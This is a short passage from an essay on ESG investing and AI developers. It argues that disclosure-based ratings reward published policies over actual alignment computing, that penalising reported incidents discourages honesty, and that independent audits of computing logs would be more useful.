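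More ESG influence would not necessarily make developers safer, because ESG investors mostly ask for documents. Eight of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026 sought a report or more disclosure. Suppose one developer spends 3% of its research computing on alignment and publishes a long policy with a board committee to oversee it, while another spends 10% and publishes very little. A rater who works from public documents would probably score the first higher. Writing a policy costs almost nothing compared with raising alignment's share of computing from 3% to 10%, so an executive who wanted a better rating would have reason to choose the policy.

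Raters can also discourage honesty if they lower a company's score each time it reports an incident, such as the test failures in Anthropic's prospectus. A developer that never looked for such incidents would have none to report and would avoid the lower score.

Disclosure would be more useful if investors could check it, so the Norwegian fund's request for regular independent audits is more valuable than another request for a report. Auditors could start with the computing logs that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep.
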